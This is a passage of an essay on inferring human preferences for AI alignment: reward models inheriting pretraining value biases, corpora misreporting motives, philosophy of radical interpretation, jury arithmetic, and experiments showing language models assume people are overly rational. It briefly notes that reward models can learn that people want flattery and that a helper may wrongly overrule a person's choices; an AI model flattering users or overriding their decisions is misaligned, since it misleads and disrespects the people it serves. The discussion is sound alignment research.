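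By contrast, data can overwhelm a prior about a coin's bias, because the competing theories give different probabilities for every toss. Suppose the coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the observer starts with odds of 4 to 1 on 60 when the truth is 40. Each head multiplies these odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Twenty tosses with eight heads and twelve tails are enough to make 40 the more probable bias, since 1.5⁴ is about 5. After a hundred tosses with forty heads, the odds are about 830 to 1 on 40.

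The *Deep Value Benchmark* deliberately confounds deep values, such as moral principles, with shallow features of the options to test language models. As long as the two occur together, there is no reason to attribute a choice to one rather than the other.

The ratio in the canteen stays at 1 only if each story can be made to fit whatever happens. Suppose the interpreter makes the cake story more specific by saying that she wants cake but orders salad because colleagues see the list, and the canteen then makes the list private. If a woman who wants cake would now order it nine times in ten, and one who wants salad would order cake only one time in ten, a private order for salad has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the salad story, and the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1. This looks like the coin example, but the nine in ten is an assumption about her planner, which the model supplies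 in Armstrong's proposal. A defender of the cake story can instead say that she still orders salad out of habit when colleagues can't see the list.

A prior from pretraining can persist in reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and models built on Gemma to words about relationships. One developer had trained a model on each base using the same human comparisons, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model. The same difference appeared in the pretrained models before any training on ratings.

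Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs under identical settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed as they added comparisons, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000. With Qwen, a third model family, a gap remained even after that many. Another group's pair still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group used a training method that preserves more of the base model. On this evidence, the difference comes from pretraining, but not necessarily from the text, since model families differ in design as well as data.

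Data did shift the prior in these experiments, but slowly. This was possible because the standard training method assumes that raters are noisily rational, which allows their comparisons to distinguish one reward function from another. But no number of comparisons can test the assumption itself. If raters regularly pick the answer that flatters them, more ratings will only strengthen the reward model's inference that people want flattery.

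### How a corpus can misreport motives

A prior learned from text can be wrong even when the model predicts the text perfectly. Suppose a hundred people order salad, eat cake instead and write about it in their diaries. Fifty of them wanted the salad, and all fifty write that they gave in to temptation. The other fifty wanted the cake, but only twenty admit it, and thirty write that they gave in because it sounds better. Eighty diaries now say the writer gave in and twenty say the writer wanted the cake, so a perfect predictor of the text gives odds of 4 to 1 that a cake eater wanted the salad, when the true odds are even. Ten million such diaries would give the same ratio. To correct it, someone would have to know how many of the people who wanted the cake misreport their motives, and the diaries don't record that.

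It is hard to say how often people write to justify themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies showing that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that the order of the questions can change how they assess their own values. This makes self-reports unreliable, but it doesn't show that they lean towards self-justification, which remains a plausible conjecture. Talat and colleagues found that three of the five datasets behind Delphi draw entirely or substantially on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers who was in the wrong, and few people tell such a story against themselves.

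Fiction probably misleads in another way. Novelists give characters motives that make the plot intelligible, so a model trained on many novels may infer one clear reason for each act. This too is conjecture, but Delphi's training data included an extreme case. Crowd workers were asked to write seven-sentence stories, each with a "moral" and an "immoral" action, so they decided which action was wrong before they wrote it.

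Editing may remove many human errors from the text that models are trained on. A published recipe, for example, doesn't mention the failed attempts that came before it. If text underreports failure, a model will underestimate how often people fail and will mistake failures for choices. It would infer, for instance, that a friend who turned up late didn't want to come. It is unclear how large this effect is, or whether it exists overall, because the internet also contains a huge number of complaints about things that went wrong.

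There is better evidence that much of what people want goes unwritten. *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* observes that humans produce most of their data for other humans, who accept what is left implicit, so explicit labels are few. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) studies users who ask an assistant to book a flight and seldom describe their preferences in full. Someone who asks for the JetBlue flight probably likes JetBlue, but if the flight is also expensive, the request doesn't show whether she likes expensive flights. A system that reasoned about why users had chosen their words was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than systems that took the words only as descriptions of actions. Some unwritten preferences can therefore be recovered if people tend to mention what matters most to them. That is an assumption about how speakers turn wants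 into words, and so about their planner.

Even an explicit statement can be ambiguous about what a person wants. Talat and colleagues point out that the answer to "should I do my homework?" may depend on the speaker's desires, goals or obligations. "She should have had the salad" could also concern what she wanted, what was good for her health or what people at her office expected. Delphi did not distinguish between such meanings, and answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you are Mormon and to drinking coffee if you are pregnant. An interpreter who relied on such a model could mistake what other people expect of the woman for what she wants.

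### What video adds

Video records what people do without requiring anyone to describe it, so it might correct some of these distortions. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when reading about them than when acting them out in virtual reality. Written accounts of what people would do may therefore be a poor guide to what they do. Video may also show failures that editors cut, such as burnt toast and missed buses, which would help a model estimate how often people fail, though both benefits are conjectural.

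A film of a woman choosing between salad and cake would not settle her motives. It might show her hand hovering over the salad before it moves to the cake, but she could be resisting temptation or checking whether anyone is watching. A model trained on silent, untitled film would be in the same position as an interpreter who sees only behaviour.

Most video comes with speech, titles and captions, and feature films have scriptwriters. When a video model seems to recognise a motive, it has probably learned that interpretation from words people attached to similar scenes, along with any errors in them. People who film themselves also choose what to show.

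Words also convey wants more efficiently than film does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that it is much easier to say that you would like coffee at eight every morning than to make it yourself at eight for several days in a row. Text may misreport motives, but it includes wants that nobody would have the patience to demonstrate.

### A short instruction to trust ordinary readings

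Armstrong could accept most of the sceptic's argument, because the proposal in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* already needs one added premise, that what people ordinarily write about each other's motives is roughly right. The premise is small, and anyone can read and dispute it. *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* similarly suggests that "we probably only need a few assumptions", though perhaps more than some optimists believe.

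This is a real gain, but a short instruction can depend on a great deal of material. "Follow local custom" is only three words long, but following it requires knowing many customs. The interpreter has openly chosen to trust this material without spelling out most of it. The word "ordinarily" also leaves a choice open, since the slimming newsletter and the restaurant review are both ordinary.

The sceptic's argument may also prove too much. Writing about trees is behaviour too, and Theorem 1 allows for writers who aim to mislead everyone about oaks. Yet nobody concludes that a model can't learn from text that oaks lose their leaves. The sceptic can answer that people can check what writers say about oaks by looking at them, and that writers have a good track record on trees.

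There is less evidence of their reliability about motives, but there is some. A man who writes that he wants to catch the 8.15 usually turns up at the station. Strictly, this shows only that his words predict his actions, and the sceptic can still deny that they name what he wants. That denial is strained when words and actions agree over a lifetime, but much more plausible when they conflict, as when the woman says she wanted salad and eats cake. Unfortunately, an interpreter most needs help with such conflicts, because somebody may be making a mistake.

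### Every method assumes something

A sceptic who objects to every unproved assumption has no method left, since inverse reinforcement learning also assumes a planner, or behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that human data differ observably from the data that the standard behavioural models generate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that it will never be realistically possible to build a behavioural model of humans entirely free of misspecification. The post *Normative assumptions* points out that human interpreters also rely on assumptions they did not derive from observation.

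A language model's reliance on an unproved assumption is no reason to prefer another method. We have to compare the particular assumptions each method makes, and the language model does fairly well on that comparison. Noisy rationality cannot represent a woman who makes the same mistake every day, whereas a language model can learn from centuries of writing about such women.

The older assumptions have the advantage of being exact formulas, so researchers can study mathematically what happens when an assumption is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines whether the inferred reward will still be close to the true one if the observed agent violates the behavioural model. An assumption spread across a pretraining corpus is much harder to analyse this way.

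### Assumptions that people can read and edit

Defenders can answer that a model's assumptions are at least open to inspection, unlike those in a friend's head. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, show one way to inspect them. In their example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she likes small classes or the liberal arts, rather than that she prefers names that come early in the alphabet. The standard method of learning preferences treats all such differences as equally plausible reasons. But a language model asked to explain the choice in words gives sensible reasons, so Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that it learned priors about reasons during pretraining.

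Their method makes these priors readable. For many pairs of options, a language model lists reasons for choosing each option, then condenses the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, one dimension runs from "public" to "private". The method matches each dimension to a direction in the numerical space that represents the options, so a preference model can learn how much a person cares about that dimension. After a person makes a choice, the system can state in plain language what it has inferred, and the person can change or remove the statement.

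Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Learning along the named dimensions predicted people's later choices better than learning along random ones, and people's edits improved the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their preferences.

The experiments show that people can extract, read and improve some of a model's assumptions, specifically those about which features of an option matter to people. The tests scored the method on how well it predicted choices, so a person who consistently made the same mistake would have counted as having a steady preference. The woman in the canteen needs a further step, which is to state in readable form which choices are mistakes.

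Developers can also compare models, as the work on Llama and Gemma shows. If they know that one family leans towards freedom and the other towards love, they can at least avoid choosing between them by accident. But they can't learn from the comparison which leaning is right, or whether either is. Repairing a system doesn't settle this either. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* says that when programmers correct an error in a system that learns values, they are often injecting their own preferences.

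The sceptic is right that text about goals needs interpreting, and that someone has to decide which writers to believe. If writers share a habit of misreporting their motives, neither reading more text nor observing more lunches will reveal it. But the choice has not "only" moved. It used to be built into a formula that everyone knew to be false, or left to one interpreter's intuition, and people can now state it in a sentence, compare it across models and correct parts of it. If the woman in the canteen reads "you want to eat healthily" on her phone and deletes it, the helper learns something it could not have seen at the counter, although accepting the deletion still means assuming that she knows what she wants.

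## Whether agreement among human interpreters makes an attribution correct

Suppose a hundred of the woman's colleagues hear about her lunches, and all say that she wants the salad but gives in to temptation at the counter. A language model says the same. As Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, people can agree like this only if they share assumptions that behaviour doesn't supply, but those assumptions could be false.

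The colleagues' agreement might matter in three ways. Perhaps wanting the salad just means being someone a good interpreter would read as wanting it. Perhaps there is a separate fact about what she wants, and the agreement of a hundred colleagues is evidence of it. Or perhaps there is no single fact, and the colleagues have settled on one of several readings that fit her behaviour equally well. Philosophers have defended all three positions, and each gives a different reason to trust or distrust a model whose readings exactly match people's.

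### Charity as a condition of having wants

Donald Davidson's 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation*, which gave the problem its usual name, considers how to interpret a stranger who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter has to know what the stranger believes to learn what his words mean, but has to know what his words mean to learn what he believes. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that the interpreter must work out both together, and he looked to decision theory for a model of how to do so. Reward inference has the same structure, since the planner and the reward function are both unknown and the evidence is a single policy.

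Davidson proposed holding belief fixed while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes the speaker is mostly right about what is in front of him. If the speaker utters the same word whenever a rabbit runs past, he probably believes there is a rabbit, so the word probably means "rabbit". Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, which means finding the speaker's beliefs largely consistent, and correspondence, which means taking him to respond to the same things in the world as the interpreter would.

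*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that Davidson thought charity was part of what interpretation is, rather than a kindness an interpreter could withhold. On his view, a creature whose behaviour made no sense under any charitable reading would have no beliefs or desires to discover. Russell's objection to the hypothesis that Kasparov wants to lose every game rests on the same idea.

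David Lewis (1974) worked out a fuller version in *Radical Interpretation*. He gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis's answer relies on a theory that everyone holds, made up of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to each other and to action. He thought these platitudes more or less define the words "belief" and "desire". On this account, a system of beliefs and desires is Karl's if it fits both the platitudes and the facts about him.

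Lewis listed six constraints on such a system. His version of charity is that the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires the interpreter thinks Karl ought to have. He softened this to allow for Karl's different life. Karl and the interpreter should share a method of learning from evidence and some basic values, which would lead each of them to roughly the beliefs and desires they actually have, but only roughly, because upbringing changes people. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example. Another constraint, the rationalization principle, is that whatever Karl does should have the highest expected utility of his options, given his beliefs and desires at the time.

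Together these constraints exclude two of the degenerate explanations of the woman's lunch. The negated greedy one has her choosing what she likes least, and the indifferent one gives her no reason to choose anything. The greedy explanation survives because Lewis lets desires vary with time, so a woman who wants salad every evening and cake every noon satisfies the rationalization principle perfectly. The two explanations a friend might give violate that principle, since each has her acting against her desires once a day. But they do better on charity if the interpreter thinks a sensible person's tastes don't reverse overnight.

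Lewis expected conflicts like this. He mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case where no interpretation fits every constraint and different compromises are equally good. The woman with the cake may be a milder case.

Another of Lewis's constraints might have helped the woman's interpreter. Under it, what Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis wrote that he rather thought there should be a matching principle for desires, but did not quite see how to state it. Reward inference needs such a principle, under which the woman's remark that she wished she had stuck to the salad would count in favour of the salad story.

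Critics have attacked charity from opposite sides. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that, on one way of applying them, Lewis's two principles are trivially confirmed by anything Karl does, so they add nothing to our understanding of him. The greedy explanation has this problem, because an interpreter can always find a momentary desire that makes the latest act rational. Colin McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, thought that charity proves too much. If people's beliefs had to be mostly true, nobody could raise sceptical doubts about the external world, which he found absurd. A similar worry applies to desires, since everyone in a society may agree that servants enjoy serving and be wrong.

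### Why popularity is not the standard

Davidson and Lewis can accept that example, because neither thinks that agreement among enough people makes a reading correct. Lewis imagined a "mighty knower" who has all the physical facts and can test every possible interpretation against the constraints. The servants' employers, by contrast, have seen only a few hours of each day and have a reason not to look more closely.

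In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) separated correctness from agreement in another way. He printed grids of 900 black and white dots, each grid showing five black bars blurred by random errors. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, a description such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes fewer. Dennett held that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it. He regarded beliefs and desires as patterns of this kind in what people do. Everyone could therefore overlook a desire that a person really has, or agree that the person has a desire they don't have.

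The philosopher Richard Rorty might hold that everyday psychology seems successful only because the people who use it encourage one another. Dennett replied that astrologers encourage one another too, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns they see, only by selling them. He contrasted them with people who predict others from their beliefs and desires, who win their bets all the time.

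This family of views, often called interpretivism, gives Armstrong's proposal its best philosophical support. If common platitudes define wanting, then a model that has learned those platitudes from human writing has learned what "want" means, and nobody has to prove separately that the platitudes are true. Lewis even insisted on keeping specialist science out of the platitudes because he thought it would change the subject.

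Under interpretivism, though, a model that applied the colleagues' platitudes to more facts would be better than one that matched their judgements exactly. The colleagues know about only a few lunches, and a perfect mimic would reproduce their ignorance along with their good sense. The better model's attributions would match theirs when it had only their information, and differ once it was told that the order list hangs on the office wall. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added a reason to consider facts about other people, admitting that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl might be the only one of his kind. If other people help determine one person's mental states, the lunches of other women bear on what this woman wants, and a large corpus describes many lunches.

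### Rival readings with nothing to settle them

Dennett's betting test can't decide between the two stories about the canteen, since people who believe either one would win the same bets. Dennett anticipated this problem in his paper, where two characters, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella in different ways. Each predicts her behaviour well and attributes his failures to noise, but they disagree about which parts of her behaviour are noise. They can even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If Jones predicts that she won't and she does, he can count it as one wrong prediction among many, as Brown does when she orders steak instead of lobster. Dennett thought that both patterns could be real and that there need be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct.

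A footnote in the same paper describes a case even closer to reward inference. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett said there is no answer to which machine it really is. The woman's interpreters are in the same position. One describes her as choosing salad except at the counter, the other as choosing cake except when ordering ahead, and neither description is shorter.

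W. V. O. Quine had reached a similar conclusion about language by imagining a translator who has only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings to go on. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that no translation could be uniquely correct. Davidson accepted this but thought it harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thought the analogy flawed because rival readings of Ella can differ in substance, and a helper that has to choose between salad and cake has more reason to side with him.

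Lewis accepted that compromises between the constraints might leave part of an interpretation undetermined, but he refused to believe that two different interpretations could both fit all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved otherwise, he wrote, they would only have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and gave little argument for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't refute him, because their decompositions have to meet only one constraint, which is to produce the observed policy. But a follower of Lewis can conclude from their result about negated rewards that simplicity is not the missing constraint.

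### Preferences that people make as they go

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues give a different reason to doubt that there is always a single fact. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values rather than simply consulting a ranking they already have. A preference only orders two options, but the values behind it, such as health or beauty, have much more content, and people sometimes have no common scale for weighing them. Someone choosing between a severe risk of poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better and still not regard them as equal.

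They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under several separate values, combines the evaluations as far as the context allows, and then decides. The second stage can give different results in different contexts. When the woman looks at a list of dishes in the evening, health counts for a lot, but at noon she is hungry and pleasure counts for more. She may have had no standing preference to be mistaken about at either time. If so, an interpreter who asks what she really prefers is asking about something she has not yet settled.

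The same paper offers a way to narrow the choice of planner. "Resource rationality" is the idea that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. People act from habit, for example, because planning every act would take too much time and attention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using this idea as a prior over how people decide, and say that, unlike a preference for simplicity, it "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Such a prior gives more weight to decisions that people reach after longer thought. If the woman considers her order carefully but grabs the cake with a queue behind her, the prior favours the salad as the better evidence of what she values.

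That is a reasonable prior, and it is also a form of charity. Part of its stated appeal is normative, since it is an attempt to make sense of people as rational creatures. It would mislead an interpreter about a woman who spends ten minutes every evening working out which order will look respectable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give language models a limited part in this scheme. They think the models have partly learned what evaluative words mean by imitating human text, but would be poor models of people on their own. They would use what the language models have learned within a more structured model of how a person decides. In the woman's case, the language model might estimate how healthy or enjoyable each dish is, while an explicit model represents how she weighs health against enjoyment.

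If her preferences are unsettled, the colleagues' unanimous verdict is too certain, and a model that reproduces it makes the same mistake. A more accurate answer would be that she values both health and pleasure and has not decided between them. A helper could then present both considerations and let her decide, although how it presents them may influence her decision.

### A hundred and one witnesses

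Many people will still feel that the woman wants one thing or the other, and that her colleagues can be right or wrong about it. On that view, their agreement is evidence of what she wants, and the strength of that evidence depends on how they came to agree.

Suppose 101 judges each say what a person wants, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, about 61 of them will usually be right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician.

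If the judges all make the same errors, however, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. The theorem also implies that if independent judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Nobody can tell from the woman's lunches whether her colleagues are each right more or less than half the time.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose a shared habit of thought misleads every judge in 30 per cent of cases, and in the rest each judge is independently right six times in seven. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, because 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. A majority of 101 judges is right about 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of ten million does no better. In this example a unanimous verdict from that many judges is nearly always wrong, because it almost never occurs unless the shared habit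 has misled them all.

The colleagues can agree because they share assumptions, but this also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, since they would all make the same error if a shared assumption were wrong. One such error may be the tendency, found in some experiments, to read other people as more rational than they are.

A model trained on the judges' own writing doesn't add another witness. Let J be everything the judges wrote and M the model's answer. If the model learned about such women only from J, then

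P(M | J, she wants salad) = P(M | J, she wants cake).

The model's answer therefore leaves the odds unchanged once the interpreter has taken J into account. Asking the model after asking the judges is much like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Asking three models trained on similar text is hardly better.

The model can still give an interpreter who has not read J the judges' opinions in a few seconds. It may also smooth out individual slips, as a majority does. And if the corpus includes something the judges didn't use, such as diaries by women who later explained what they had wanted, the model adds some evidence beyond the judges' opinions. But a model that matches the judges' verdicts in every case is right exactly as often as they are, so if they are right 60 per cent of the time, the model is too.

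### How far people do agree

The colleagues' unanimity was hypothetical. To show that human judgements about rationality vary, Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's 1984 comparison of how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. The explanations differed systematically, and Miller related this to "contrasting cultural conceptions of the person" rather than to differences in experience or information. If Miller is right, more facts about the woman would not necessarily lead the two groups to agree about her.

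People within one culture also disagree about what is rational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied this in 1974 with the Allais paradox, which involves two choices. In the standard version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second.

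Expected utility theory cannot justify both choices. Let u be the value of each prize, with u($0) = 0. Taking the certain million implies that u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), which simplifies to

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

The second choice implies the opposite. An interpreter can say that these people made a mistake, or that they reasonably care about certainty for its own sake. Slovic and Tversky found that participants disagreed about the rational answer, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Under Lewis's rationalization principle, at least one of the choices would be a lapse, whereas *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory.

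A 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found that question order can change how people assess their own values. A woman who has just been asked about her health may describe her lunch differently from one who has just been asked about her favourite treats. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition contains information about whoever produced it, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked.

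All three studies are more than forty years old. As Armstrong and Mindermann report them, they show that people disagree, but not how often they do so about everyday cases like the woman's. Differences between individuals might even make a crowd more reliable, since they suggest that not every error is shared. Differences between cultures do not help in that way if all the judges come from one culture. A hundred American judges may all make an error that is common in their culture, and a model that learned mostly from American writing will make it too.

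Cultural differences also make it unclear what it would mean for a model to match human judgments exactly. If most Americans called eating the cake a lapse and most Indians explained it by her circumstances, a model with a single answer could match the majority of only one group. It could report the distribution of answers in each group, but the interpreter would then have to choose between them, which is another normative assumption.

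### If evolution produced the agreement

Some assumptions may be common to all cultures because they are part of human nature. People would then agree more widely, but their agreement might not be better evidence. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped people's values regardless of whether those values are correct. In their example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you have lost your reason to hold it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill because it favours judgements that help people reproduce, whether or not those judgements are true.

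Dale and Saad are concerned with values in general, and their argument needs adapting to claims about what a particular woman wants. It still applies there, because selection could act only on the consequences of how people read each other. Misjudging what a rival wanted could be fatal, so selection should have made people good at predicting behaviour, and that is a good reason to trust their predictions. But if two readings of a person led to the same predictions and the same treatment, an ancestor who held the false one left just as many descendants. If the readings led to different treatment, selection favoured the treatment that served the reader, which might be to blame the person for a lapse whether or not it was one.

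Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are highly controversial. Some critics reply that these arguments would discredit too many other beliefs. Others look for a third factor that explains why evolved values might still be roughly correct, for instance that survival is usually good and selection made people value it. Dale and Saad add that when an argument would overturn a large part of what someone believes, rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than giving up those beliefs. Narrower debunking arguments, which target only certain values, are harder to dismiss this way.

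An interpretivist can reply more directly by comparing wanting to etiquette. People's attitudes settle what good manners are, so evolution could not have misled people about them. The philosopher Sharon Street defends a similar view of moral facts. If common platitudes define wanting, people with a different evolutionary history would have had a different concept rather than false beliefs about ours.

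The reply has limits. Dale and Saad consider the view that moral facts are whatever people would settle on after full reflection with full information. If someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong would give up that belief on learning how it evolved, then on this view evidence about the belief's origins is evidence that it is false. Similarly, an ideal interpreter that learned why people are so quick to see weakness in one another might stop interpreting every slice of cake someone eats as a lapse.

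Dale and Saad doubt that imitating people or inferring their values from behaviour would teach an AI to handle such arguments, partly because the experts it would learn from disagree with one another. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. Their toy example is three copies of GPT-4, each trained to respond as a person with a different moral theory.

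The jury calculation exposes a weakness in that example. The copies have the same pretraining, so they share any errors from it that the later training doesn't correct. Dale and Saad also mention varying the architecture and the training data, which should help more, though every corpus of human writing comes from the same evolved species. But the parliament's main protection is that disagreement stops it from acting, and this doesn't depend on agreement being proof. In the canteen, a helper run this way would leave the woman's order and her cake alone whenever its members interpreted her differently, and would overrule her only if all of them made the same mistake.

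## Whether language models can tell mistakes from preferences

If people tend to read one another as more rational than they are, language models that learned about behaviour from human writing may share this bias. A model with this bias would be too quick to conclude that the woman in the canteen wants whatever she takes.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models from 2024 make this assumption. In one task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose. In the other, they inferred people's preferences from their choices.

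### Predicting what gamblers choose

Liu and colleagues drew the gambles from a collection of about 13,000 problems, using 9,831 of them. A simple problem offers a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so the researchers knew what share chose each option. They compared the models' predictions with these shares and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the highest expected value (the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability).

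| Whose choices or predictions | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.57 | 0.46 |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but real people did so much less consistently. Its predictions were similar when the prompt specified the chooser's age and sex, and it made similar choices when the researchers asked it to play the gambles itself. The models' predictions were also unrealistic when they answered immediately. GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers were consistent with it sometimes ignoring the probabilities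 altogether.

The correlation of 0.48 makes people seem to depart from the rule slightly more than they do, because it compares the share of people choosing an option with an all-or-nothing answer. If most people took the better gamble in every problem, but the share taking the first option was spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across problems, the correlation would be about 0.87 rather than 1, which is still far above 0.48.

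A more serious problem is that the prompt told the models each person chose "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that took this literally would predict that people choose the option with the highest expected value, so part of the rationality the researchers found came from their own prompt.

They also asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices. Its step-by-step predictions correlated 0.87 with the highest expected value, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age. But the monkey predictions correlated more strongly with real people's choices, at 0.63 instead of 0.53 to 0.55. Purely random errors would have lowered both correlations, so GPT-4o probably predicted that monkeys would make some of the same systematic errors as people. It could therefore model a chooser more like a real person than the one it modelled when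 the prompt described a person.

### Reading preferences from sweets and electric shocks

The second task came from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). Students ranked 47 cards, each showing an imaginary person's choice between bags of sweets, by how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet, X. Someone who takes a single X over a bag of four other sweets probably likes X a lot, but someone who takes X along with three other sweets, and turns down a bag containing only one sweet, may just want more sweets.

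Jern and colleagues compared the students' rankings with a calculation that assumes noisy rationality and uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. In their worked example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, and the probability that it is worth 2 starts at 40 per cent. If the person chooses X over A and B, each in its own bag, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 56 per cent. If she chooses a bag of X and A over a bag containing only B, it rises to 45 per cent. If both bags contain X, it stays at 40 per cent. Rankings based on this kind of calculation had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average rankings.

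A second group of students saw the same cards with electric shocks instead of sweets, and judged how well each person tolerated shock X. The correlation fell to 0.90, or 0.93 for a version of the calculation that gives the probability that X is the most tolerable shock. The students also agreed less with one another. For 21 of the 39 students whose rankings the researchers analysed in this group, a single simple feature of the cards predicted the ranking better than the calculation did.

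Liu and colleagues gave the models the same choices two at a time and built rankings from their answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated 0.97 with the students' for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Its rankings for shocks correlated less with both versions of the calculation, reaching 0.74 with the better one. GPT-4o may therefore share some of the shortcuts that people use when the calculation gets harder.

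Liu and colleagues conclude from the two tasks that models reproduce people's expectation that others will act rationally, but do not represent how people actually act. If so, a model can match human interpreters almost perfectly and still be wrong wherever the interpreters are wrong.

The evidence for a shared error is indirect, however. The people on the cards are imaginary, so they have no real preferences, and the 0.97 measures the readings' similarity, not their accuracy. The error did appear in the gambling task, but Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict one another's choices in that task. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than those others actually were. This suggests that people and models err in the same direction, but not that they err by the same amount.

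People also assume something weaker than perfect rationality. In another experiment by Jern and colleagues, 30 people judged that someone who chose a sweet repeatedly liked it more than someone who chose it once in the same situation. An observer who assumed that people always pick the best option would learn nothing new from the repeated choices, so the participants must have allowed for occasional slips, which fits noisy rationality. They had no reason to consider any other kind of error, because the cards didn't show anyone ordering ahead or passing a cake on the way to the till.

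Even under noisy rationality, an interpreter's conclusions depend on how reliable it thinks people are. Suppose people order the dish they want 70 per cent of the time, but the interpreter believes they do so 95 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the interpreter should be 70 per cent sure that a person who orders salad wants it, but it will be 95 per cent sure. In the earlier calibration example, the same overconfidence led a helper to overrule the woman when it should have left her alone.

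### A dislike of risk, or a mistake

Someone who turns down a gamble for a sure sum with a lower expected value may be making a mistake or may dislike risk. Suppose a woman chooses $50 for certain over a 55 per cent chance of $100, which has an expected value of $55. She may want as much money as possible and have misjudged the gamble, or each extra dollar may matter less to her than the one before. If she values a sum of money at its square root, the certain $50 is worth about 7.1 to her and the gamble is worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so she chose correctly.

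Both explanations produce the same choice, so they are two decompositions of it, but they call for different help. An adviser who accepts the first might move her savings into shares, while one who accepts the second might leave them in the bank. Liu and colleagues assume the first explanation when they use expected value as the standard of rationality.

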